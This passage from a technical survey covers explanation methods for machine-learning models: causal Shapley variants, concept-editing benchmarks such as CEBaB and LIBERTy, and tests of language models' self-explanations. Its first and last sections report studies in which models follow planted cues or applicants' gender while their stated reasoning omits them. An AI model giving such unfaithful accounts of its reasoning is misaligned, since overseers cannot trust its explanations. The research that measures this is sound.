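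In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that mentions a cue is also better at resisting it. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 questions about the colours of shapes, all of which it had answered correctly without cues. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those its reasoning did not mention the marks. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model mentioned cues more often but was less accurate. It chose the wrong answer 49 times and failed to mention any cue only 6 times.

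Most of that openness concerned the written hint. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with reasoning that named only the hint, and just 8 with reasoning that named the marks. When asked to give its evidence and acknowledge any cues, the model named a cue in every wrong answer on a set of 40 questions, but it still followed the cues 39 times. The exact rates may not apply to the largest current systems, because results varied across the four open-weight models in the main comparison and all four have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Still, counting how often a model mentions cues cannot replace measuring how often it follows them.

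### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Planted shortcuts are mostly easier to find than real ones. A tag or an actor's name has a clear boundary, and the researcher knows where it is. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a chest X-ray contained clues to which hospital it came from. That signal is closer to the background blur, which the heat maps handled worst. Finding a planted tag is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a diffuse shortcut, though missing the tag is a bad sign for harder cases.

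*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for unknown shortcuts in text classifiers by generating many guesses and testing each one. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks any text for the pattern. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in each of two separate parts of the data. It then edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

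They applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data (odds ratio 2.86), but this does not show that a given model uses the word. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, the edits confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model trained on the same task. The confirmed patterns included known biases that nobody had told the program to look for. In a separate test on sentiment classifiers, the program found correlated patterns but none that the models relied on.

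The search can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can write as a rule. This suits patterns in words and sentence structure, but the many small differences between two hospitals' X-rays would be much harder to write as a rule.

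## Shapley values computed with a causal graph

Suppose a model predicts a city's bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. The season is not in its formula but still affects the prediction, because winter makes days cold. The marginal rule gives the season no credit. The conditional rule gives it some, but only because season and temperature are correlated, and it would give the same credit if temperature caused the season. To distinguish these cases, several variants of Shapley values require the user to supply at least part of a causal graph of the features.

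Suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for each additional degree, and the yearly average temperature is 15°C. On a winter day when it is 13°C instead of the seasonal norm of 5°C, the model predicts 200 rentals below average. Someone who knew only the season would expect 5°C, and therefore a prediction 1,000 below average. If the season comes first in the Shapley calculation, it gets −1,000, and the temperature gets +800 because the day is mild. If the temperature comes first, it gets −200 and the season gets 0.

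### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Their score for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is an order of the features, $B_\pi$ is the set that comes before $i$ in it, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Ordinary Shapley values weight all orders equally. Asymmetric values give zero weight to any order that puts an effect before its known cause. On the winter day only one order remains, so the season gets −1,000 and the temperature +800.

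The function $v$ is the average of the model's output under the conditional rule, so these scores explain the model. They still add up to the full difference from the average prediction, but they don't satisfy the axiom that features which always contribute equally get equal shares. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage because, if one feature completely determines another, a user may want all the credit to go to the cause.

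Asymmetric Shapley values need only a rough causal order. One experiment used a neural network trained on American census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The only constraint was that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the network's accuracy. Ordinary Shapley values had assigned most of that credit to features that sex helps to predict, such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

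### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

To compute this, the software fixes the features in $S$ and draws the absent ones in causal order, each from its distribution given its direct causes. Fixing a feature therefore changes the features it causes but not the ones that cause it. On the winter day, the season gets −500, the average of −1,000 and 0, and the temperature gets +300, the average of +800 and −200.

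The conditional rule gives the same scores here because the model ignores the season. Heskes and colleagues show the difference with a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores the temperature. The conditional rule gives the temperature some credit, since a cold day is probably a winter day. The causal rule gives it none, because changing the temperature does not change the season.

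The new value function also lets the user split each contribution in two. Suppose feature $i$ joins the set $S$, and let $X_R$ be the features still absent. The direct effect is

$$E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

and the indirect effect is

$$E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)] - E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

The direct effect is how much the prediction moves when feature $i$ changes and the absent features keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is how much further it moves when that distribution then shifts in response. The season's −500 is entirely indirect, and the temperature's +300 is entirely direct. A feature that the model ignores always has a direct effect of zero, so a non-zero direct effect shows an auditor that the model uses the feature.

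Heskes and colleagues use causal Shapley values to explain the model's output. They imagine changing the real season, letting the weather change with it, and then running the model, whereas Janzing and colleagues imagine typing a new value into one input field.

Heskes and colleagues tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with a tree-based model and a partial order of trend, then season, then weather. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December 2012. Both days had temperatures of about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal rule explained both predictions in nearly the same way, through the temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, while causal values gave weight to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal result because it resembles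 the way people judge causes, but they did not test it on users.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* offers some evidence that causal Shapley values match real effects. It compared each method's ranking of the features with the true effects of intervening on them, using simulated data with a known causal model. For features at the top of the causal graph, causal Shapley values matched the true effects almost perfectly, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse. But the causal methods were given the correct graph and the exact equations, which no analyst of real data has.

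The choice of rule can affect an audit for discrimination. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Watson assumed that race, age and sex come before the number of prior offences and the type of charge. Race then got more credit under the causal rule than under the marginal one, because the causal rule includes effects that run through the criminal record. Watson still recommends the marginal rule for learning what a model has learned, and the causal rule for questions about the process that produced the data.

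### The breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

In the bicycle example, the features cause the outcome. Diagnosis usually runs the other way, from symptoms and test results back to the disease that caused them, and there the ordinary scores can have the wrong sign. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

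$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they eat. Breakfasts average 60 g of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25 g.

Suppose the reading is 125. After 20 g of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so diabetes is the better explanation, with a probability of about 0.96. After 100 g, the expected reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so breakfast alone accounts for the result, and the probability of diabetes falls to about 0.00006.

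Among patients with the same reading, then, those who ate more are much less likely to have diabetes. Carbohydrate looks protective, although in this example it has no effect on the disease and no correlation with it. The graph is

$$C \rightarrow G \leftarrow Y$$

Glucose is a collider, and holding it fixed creates this misleading correlation, known as collider bias. Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable, like the empty corner of a film that shows only exposure. Carbohydrate helps only by removing noise from the glucose reading.

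Ordinary Shapley values have the same bias because half of carbohydrate's score comes from adding it when glucose is already known. Given only a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is 0.073. Learning that the patient ate 20 g of carbohydrate raises it to 0.96, so carbohydrate scores half the difference, +0.44. If the patient ate 100 g instead, carbohydrate scores −0.04. A reader who took these scores as causal effects would wrongly conclude that eating more carbohydrate lowers the risk of diabetes.

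### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the feature they are scoring differently from the other features, which they call its context. They observe the feature but set the context by intervention:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr)$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of the other features. The "cc" in cc-Shapley stands for "causal context". The scores explain the outcome $Y$, not a particular model's output.

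The intervention works as if doctors used an infusion to hold every patient's glucose at 125. The reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what a patient ate doesn't help predict the disease. The probability stays at 0.15 whether the patient ate 20 g or 100 g of carbohydrate. Carbohydrate therefore scores zero with glucose as its context, and it also scores zero alone.

Another variant, do-Shapley, sets all the features in the formula by intervention and also explains the outcome. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, define its value function as $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. For a reading of 125 and a model that has learned the probabilities exactly, the example's equations give these scores:

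| Method | Carbohydrate, after 20 g | Glucose, after 20 g | Carbohydrate, after 100 g | Glucose, after 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (conditional) | +0.44 | +0.36 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | +0.81 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Causal | +0.37 | +0.44 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.36 | 0 | −0.11 |

The do-Shapley scores are all zero because neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes in this example. These scores are correct for someone looking for causes to treat, but useless to someone who wants to know which test result to look at.

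Martin and Haufe count the negative causal Shapley value for carbohydrate as an error. It is wrong as a description of diabetes, but causal Shapley values are supposed to explain the model, and this model does use carbohydrate. With the glucose field at 125, changing the carbohydrate field from 20 to 100 lowers the output from 0.96 to almost zero. An auditor who relied on cc-Shapley would see a value of zero for a feature that strongly affects the output, which is a case of missed reliance.

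The cc-Shapley scores also do not add up to the prediction. After 20 g, the probability of diabetes is 0.81 above average, but the two scores total only 0.36. Asymmetric values do add up, and they also give carbohydrate zero. Martin and Haufe object to them using the example of a disease that causes one symptom, which then causes a second. The first symptom must come first in the order, and once it is known the second adds nothing, so the second scores zero even if it is a good sign of the disease by itself.

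### What the zero guarantees

The main theoretical result for cc-Shapley generalises the breakfast example. If every path between a feature and the outcome is blocked in the causal graph, the feature's score is zero, whatever the other features are. The proof relies on interventions only deleting arrows, which can block a path but, unlike observing a collider, can never open one.

The guarantee does not cover features that correlate with the outcome through a confounder. With the worked example's made-up shares of tagged chest films, the hospital token has a cc-Shapley value of 26.7% − 10.3%, or 16.4 percentage points, on a tagged film when it is the only feature. Adding the hospital as a second feature halves this to 8.2 points, because the token is uninformative once the hospital is fixed. The score is still positive, even though the token has no effect on pneumonia. Martin and Haufe allow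 such associations on purpose, since a diagnostic sign can be useful without being a cause. A non-zero cc-Shapley value is therefore not evidence that changing the feature would change the outcome.

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to score each feature alone, by how much it changes the expected outcome when nothing else is known. Carbohydrate again gets zero. The trouble is that some features matter only in combination. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let $Y = X_1 \times X_2$. Knowing either feature leaves the expected outcome at 0, so both univariate scores are 0, yet the two features together determine $Y$ exactly. When both are +1, cc-Shapley gives each of them ½. (Martin and Haufe code the features as 0 and 1, but then the univariate scores are not zero.)

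### Simulations and proteins

Martin and Haufe tested the method on 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each. They measured how strongly one feature predicted the outcome on its own, with a second feature observed, and with the second feature set by intervention. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's coefficient a lot, while setting it made no difference. In this test, an algorithm inferred the graphs from the data instead of the team supplying them, but the simulations met the algorithm's requirements of linear equations and non-Gaussian noise.

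In a second simulation, body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes and also raised two blood-sugar measurements, both directly and through the disease. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, because a high BMI offered another explanation for high blood sugar. The cc-Shapley values correctly showed that a high BMI raised the risk.

The one real data set contains protein concentrations, with a causal graph from earlier laboratory work. The task was to predict the level of the protein PKA from the levels of seven others. When PKC, one of the seven, was considered alone, high levels of it were associated with slightly more PKA, but the ordinary Shapley values for high PKC levels were mixed or negative. The cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association.

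The protein experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. Martin and Haufe fitted a causal model with the given graph to the measurements, then computed all the scores on data simulated from that model. Nobody knows the correct importance of each protein, so the main sign of success was closer agreement with the univariate scores, which the method was meant to improve on. The experiment does show that the two kinds of Shapley value can disagree in a realistic network.

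### When the graph is wrong

All these corrections depend on the graph, and analysts often cannot tell from the data that it is wrong. Suppose an analyst believes that carbohydrate raises glucose and that both cause diabetes. A graph with an arrow between every pair of three variables can fit any data set, so no statistical test would reject this one outright. In this graph, setting glucose to 125 has the same result as observing it among patients who ate the same breakfast. The probability of diabetes is again 0.96 after 20 g and 0.00006 after 100 g. Carbohydrate's cc-Shapley value becomes +0.37 after 20 g and −0.11 after 100 g, so a large breakfast again appears to protect against diabetes, and the analyst would now interpret this as a causal effect.

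Heskes and colleagues make a similar point about their own method and the asymmetric one. They describe four graphs that fit the same data but lead to different scores, and Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, sets out the results in full. With the numbers from the winter day, call the features A and B, where the model uses only B. These are the possible scores for A:

| Supplied graph | Asymmetric | Causal |
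|---|---|---|
| A causes B | −1,000 | −500 |
| B causes A | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | −500 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | −500 | −500 |

The data and the model are the same in every row. A user who is unsure of the graph could report anything from no effect to a loss of 1,000 rentals.

Asymmetric Shapley values can also change when the user adds an arrow with zero effect to the graph. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If the user adds a zero-effect arrow from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, while the causal values stay at ¼ each.

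*Causal Integrated Gradients* measured the damage from a wrong graph on a larger scale. It is not a Shapley method, but it also passes credit from effects back to their causes. The test used simulated gene data, and the task was to find the genes that drive the simulation. A score of 0 means a random ranking and 100 a perfect one. With the correct graph the method scored 97.8. Changing some of the links among the driving genes gave these scores:

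| Share of links changed | Reversed | Removed | False links added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78.6 | 93.3 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 61.8 | 89.5 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 50.7 | 70.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most harm. False links did little harm, probably because the method estimates the strength of each link from data, and the estimate is close to zero where there is no real dependence. This is only partly reassuring, because the false links were random. An analyst is most likely to draw a false arrow between two strongly correlated features, and its estimated strength would not be close to zero.

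### Hidden confounders

A missing common cause is harder to notice than a reversed arrow, because it may not appear in the data set. Heskes and colleagues give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea in a model that predicts hours of sleep. The two conditions may cause each other, or a genetic predisposition may cause both. If the model uses only sleep apnoea, obesity gets credit only if the two conditions cause each other. The software package *shapr* (2025) lets users group such features without ordering them, but users must state whether the group has a hidden common cause.

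For do-Shapley, the user can draw the hidden confounder in the graph and check whether the scores are still identifiable, meaning that the data and the graph together determine them. This used to require checking each set of features the calculation encountered. Witter and colleagues prove that checking the effect of each feature on its own is enough. If all of these effects are identifiable, so are the effects of every combination of features, and if any is not, the full set of scores is not identifiable. With 20 features, that means 20 checks instead of up to a million.

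This check protects only against confounders included in the graph. If an analyst leaves out the hospital and draws an arrow from the token to pneumonia, the effect is identifiable in that graph and the do-Shapley value for a tagged film is 16.4 points, although the true value is zero. cc-Shapley assumes that there are no hidden confounders. *Causal Integrated Gradients* adds a hidden confounder's influence to the direct effect of the feature it acts on.

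Some users get the graph from an algorithm, as in *Causal SHAP* (2025), but this replaces their own assumptions with the algorithm's. Others compute the scores under several graphs. Bucur cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues that used three plausible partial graphs to examine how social and economic conditions affected the spread of COVID-19 in the United States. If a feature's score changes sign from one graph to another, it depends on an assumption about the graph. A stable score could still be wrong, because all of the graphs may lack the same confounder.

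## Editing a concept and measuring the change in output

An analyst studying a black-box model often doesn't need to rely on a causal graph, because they can intervene directly by changing the concept in the input, keeping everything else the same, and running the model again.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined what such an experiment measures. The causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept $C$ on a model $f$ with input $X$ is

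$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = E[f(X) \mid do(C = 1)] - E[f(X) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as praise for the service in a restaurant review.
2. For each input in a sample, produce an edited copy that differs only in that concept.
3. Run the model on both versions.
4. Subtract the output without the concept from the output with it, and average the differences.

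Suppose a model scores restaurant reviews. It gives 0.9 if the review praises the food and 0.3 if it doesn't, and it ignores service. Restaurants with good food tend to have good service too, so 80% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, compared with 20% of the rest. The average score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 for reviews that praise the service and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 for the others. Anyone comparing the two groups would see a gap of 0.36 and might wrongly conclude that praise for service affects the model's score.

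Adding praise for the service to every review that lacks it, and deleting it from every review that has it, leaves the comments on the food unchanged. Every score therefore stays the same, and the causal concept effect of service is 0. Editing the comments on the food changes every score by 0.6.

### Edits that change too much

The second step is the hard one, because editing one concept tends to change the concepts correlated with it in the data. Suppose an analyst trains a text generator on these reviews and uses it to write some that praise the service and some that don't. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second also praise the food, as in the original data, the measured effect of service is 0.36, the same as the observed gap, because the edits have reproduced the spurious correlation.

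A more careful editor causes a smaller error. Suppose it adds praise for the service to reviews that lack it, and in a tenth of those that don't praise the food, it also adds praise for the food. The measured effect is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048, although the model's output still doesn't depend on what the review says about service.

Goyal and colleagues studied this problem with images they could edit exactly. In one data set, each image contained a single red or green bar, and a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, recolouring a bar still didn't change the network's prediction. The true effect of colour was therefore 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum. In a second data set, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers.

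Exact edits are rarely possible with ordinary photographs, so the team also trained a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Their version also used labels for the class and the concept. In one method, they decoded a random code twice, with and without the concept, and compared the classifier's outputs for the two generated images. In the other, they encoded a real image, decoded it with the concept flipped, and compared the classifier's outputs for the new image and the original.

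| Share of each class with the concept (red, or the object) | True effect | Two generated images | Real and generated image | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
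| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The observed gap was always larger than the true effect. Estimates from comparing two generated images were within about 0.05 of the true effect. Estimates from comparing a real image with a generated one were often far too small, possibly because the code for a red bar still contains some information about its color.

Goyal and colleagues warn that the generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier, for example by drawing cars when asked for bicycles. They suggest checking that editing the class itself has a large effect and that editing a randomly assigned dummy label has none. On a set of coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 for the class, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy label. The second check is too easy to pass, though, because a random label correlates with nothing, and the problem arises with concepts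 that correlate with something the model uses.

Such errors are hard to avoid when editing photographs of faces. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explained a classifier that labels people young or old. They used StarGAN, a generator that redraws a photograph to fit a new list of attributes. A generator trained with age as its only attribute may learn to add gray hair whenever it makes someone look older. Listing gray hair as a separate attribute can help the generator learn to change age without adding gray hair.

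But age was itself a yes-or-no attribute, so StarGAN shifts every "young" face towards a typical young face, whichever concept the analyst is editing. If the person was close to the boundary between young and old, this unintended change in age can flip the classification, and the analyst would then wrongly attribute the flip to the edited concept. Comparing the edited image with an unedited one from the same generator, as in Goyal and colleagues' first method, should remove much of this error because both images share it.

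In Bjøru and colleagues' test, adding gray hair alone changed the classification to old for 31.8% of the people without gray hair who had been classified as young. The figure was 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women. These results could be a useful warning of bias, but the generated gray-haired faces were of poor quality, which may have caused some of the changes.

### Reviews that people rewrote

People can edit text by hand, without training a generator. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them. They asked the workers to change what a review said about its food, service, ambiance or noise and leave everything else as it was. For example, a worker might make the comments on the service positive or remove them. In the paper's simplified example, a review that praises the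 lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter is edited to describe a friendly waiter, and its rating rises from four stars to five. The final collection has 15,089 texts.

Five other workers labelled each text on all four aspects, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. The benchmark uses only pairs of texts whose labels differ in a single aspect, which helps avoid the error in the previous examples. But many of the edits were substantial, and they may also have changed things that nobody labelled, such as tone or length.

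The pairs make it possible to compare a model's response to an edit with people's. These are the average changes in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for human raters and for a version of the language model BERT that the team trained to predict the ratings:

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
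| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. The effects rank in the same order, but BERT responds to service almost 50% more strongly than people do. It may have learned to treat good service as a sign of good food, which would be a mild version of the shortcut that the imaginary review scorer avoids.

The benchmark is mainly for testing explanation methods. For each pair, the difference between the model's two outputs is the true individual effect of the edit, and a method's error is how far its predicted effect is from the true one. The team tested six methods, including TCAV and a version of SHAP for concepts, against a simple baseline called matching, which compares real reviews without editing them. To estimate the effect of better service on a review with good food, matching finds another real review with good food and good service,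 and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

Matching did best overall, although the other methods include some of the best-known ways of scoring concepts. Only two of the six methods equalled it on any of the three error measures. Like the back-door adjustment, matching works because it compares reviews that agree on the other relevant concepts. In the review example, matching on food correctly gives service an effect of 0, but it would give 0.36 if nobody had labelled the food comments.

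### Language models as editors

Human rewriting is slow and expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used language models instead. They prompted ChatGPT to change one concept and leave other specified concepts alone. They used the edits to explain five sentiment models on the CEBaB reviews, averaging over 24 kinds of change (six for each of the four aspects).

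With a few examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for matching reviews at random. T5, a much smaller language model that the team trained on human edits, did slightly better at 0.28. Averaging over ten edits or ten matches reduced every error, to 0.28 for ChatGPT and 0.46 for the best matching method. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Its error fell to 0.09 when the human-written answers were among the candidates, so it was limited mainly by the supply of reviews.

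Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it scores one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect on the model. They also prove that methods that use only observed data cannot always be order-faithful. Their proof adds a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the observed data the same. Such a method gives the same ranking with and without the confounder, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

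The other half of the theorem is that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof assumes that the edited texts get the same average output as a true intervention would produce, so it does not cover an editor that adds unrequested praise for the food.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic version that edits time series, such as recordings of athletes' movements. The method trains a sparse autoencoder to break each series into components, changes one component, rebuilds the series and runs the black-box model on it. The paper proves that two effects are ranked correctly if the editing error is small enough. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.25, for example, errors of up to 0.02 in each cannot reverse their order, but errors of 0.03 can, by turning them into 0.27 and 0.28. Small differences between concepts' effects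 are therefore not worth reporting unless the edits are very accurate.

### A benchmark with known equations

Some of the researchers behind this work later built a successor to CEBaB, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), on which language models' edits did worse than matching. They argue that CEBaB rewarded language models for imitating human editors. People and language models both make small changes to an existing text, so their edits tend to be similar, and CEBaB counted this similarity as accuracy.

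The new benchmark uses a language model, GPT-4o, instead of human editors. The team wrote a structural causal model for each of three tasks: predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work, identifying a disease from a forum post, and judging a job applicant from a personal statement. Each causal model's equations and random noise set the values of the concepts. GPT-4o then writes the text from those values, an invented persona, and a template based on a real or typical text.

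To produce a counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, persona and template, changes one concept, recalculates any concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o runs without randomness, so nothing else about the process changes. There are 3,247 pairs of texts, averaging more than 300 words each.

The team used the pairs to test explanations of five models. They reported each explanation's error and its order score, which is how often it ranked two changes correctly (guessing would give about 0.5). Edits by the language model Gemini had an error of 0.55 and an order score of 0.49. The best of the matching methods had an error of 0.34 and an order score of 0.74. It measures similarity with a network that the team trained on the same task as the models it explains.

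Part of that advantage may arise because the matching network resembles the explained model. In one comparison, both were versions of DeBERTa, and matching had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.50 for Gemini's edits. The gap was much smaller when the explained model was GPT-4o, with errors of 0.48 for matching and 0.58 for Gemini's edits.

Another difference from CEBaB is that changing one concept in the new benchmark can change others too, by amounts that depend on equations Gemini has never seen. Matching has an advantage because it uses texts that the same equations produced. The results are good evidence that a language model cannot guess how one concept affects another in an unfamiliar setting, but weaker evidence that it cannot edit one concept without changing the others.

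Even the best method missed important concepts. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants. The best matching method listed age instead of race, and the method using Gemini's edits listed socioeconomic status instead, so an auditor using either would have missed the model's reliance on race.

Toker and colleagues also report that language models that had not been trained on the data were less sensitive to race, gender and age, and they suggest that developers' safety training is the reason. Their figures are mixed. GPT-4o reacted weakly to gender and age, but in the nurse interviews it reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models did. Some of the low figures for job applicants may also come from incomplete edits. Human annotators found only 84.7% of the intended concept values in the applicants' statements, compared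 with 100% in the disease posts. A model can't react to a change of race that the applicant's statement doesn't reveal.

### Holding other concepts fixed or letting them respond

So far, the effect of service on the review scorer has been 0 because the edits left the food comments alone. But slow service can let the food go cold. Suppose better service would lead to praise for the food in a quarter of the reviews that currently praise neither. Among reviews that don't praise the service, 80% don't praise the food either, so their average score would rise by 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12, even though the scorer still ignores service.

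Both answers are correct. The direct effect is 0 because the model doesn't use comments on the service. The total effect is 0.12, which is how much the model's scores would rise if restaurants improved their service. Gat and colleagues advise holding confounders fixed when measuring either effect. Mediators, the concepts that the edited one affects, should be free to change when measuring the total effect and held fixed when measuring the direct effect.

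Bjøru and colleagues' framework has three parts: a structural causal model of the concepts, a generator that turns concepts into an image, and the classifier. To answer a question such as "would the classifier label this person attractive if they wore makeup?", the program sets makeup in the causal model, works out how the other concepts would change, generates an image for each possible result, and runs the classifier on each image. The answer is the probability that the change would flip the classification.

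For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labeled unattractive, adding makeup flipped the classification with probability 0.353 when the other concepts stayed fixed. The probability was 0.410 when those concepts could change as a result, because in the causal model makeup also affects whether the nose looks pointed and the eyebrows arched. The model's exact equations are uncertain, but across all equations that fit the data and the causal graph, this second probability ranged from 0.401 to 0.442.

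Whether other attributes are held fixed can matter more for one person than for a group. The team estimated the probability that the age classifier would label a particular young woman old if she were old. It was 0 when her hair colour and lack of glasses were held fixed, and 0.121 when grey hair and glasses could follow from age.

These figures depend on the graph, so this approach brings back the problem that direct editing seemed to avoid. The team used a language model to choose the directions of some arrows, and the graph includes an arrow from gender to smiling. They acknowledge that this arrow may reflect social expectations or how the photographs were selected. If it reflects selection, changing the smile along with gender would build a spurious correlation into the edit by design.

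Holding the other concepts fixed is safer for detecting shortcuts. In Toker and colleagues' equations for job applicants, gender affects the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. A model that predicted quality perfectly from those concepts and ignored gender would still show a gender effect of about 0.37 on the paper's scale. The benchmark would count this effect as correct, but an auditor who took it to mean that the model reads gender from the text would be wrong.

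Holding everything fixed is also easier for a language model. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for Gemini on the job applications, using three of the explained models:

| Instruction to the editor | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Change it and fix all other concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Change it and fix the confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Change it, fix the confounders and let the mediators vary | 0.57 | 0.54 |

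The paper's text calls the last prompt the best and uses it in the main comparison, but the second prompt did better on both measures. Its lead is surprising because the true effects in this benchmark include changes in the mediators. Gemini's predictions of those changes apparently added more error than they removed. Using the second prompt would not have changed the overall result, since matching still did much better.

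### Testing the reasons a language model gives

Researchers can also use edits to check the explanations that language models give for their own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never gender.

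The experiments in the earlier section on planted shortcuts added misleading cues to a question. Matton and colleagues instead edit the concepts that are already there. An auxiliary language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to remove each one or swap its value. The model under test then answers every version 50 times. The effect of changing concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ in question $x$ is

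$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if the edit doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. If a concept has several alternative values, the method averages over them.

GPT-4o also checks how often the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between how much a concept affects the answer and how often the explanations cite it. A question may contain only a few concepts, so a statistical model pools information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

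The team tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. These are the scores, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
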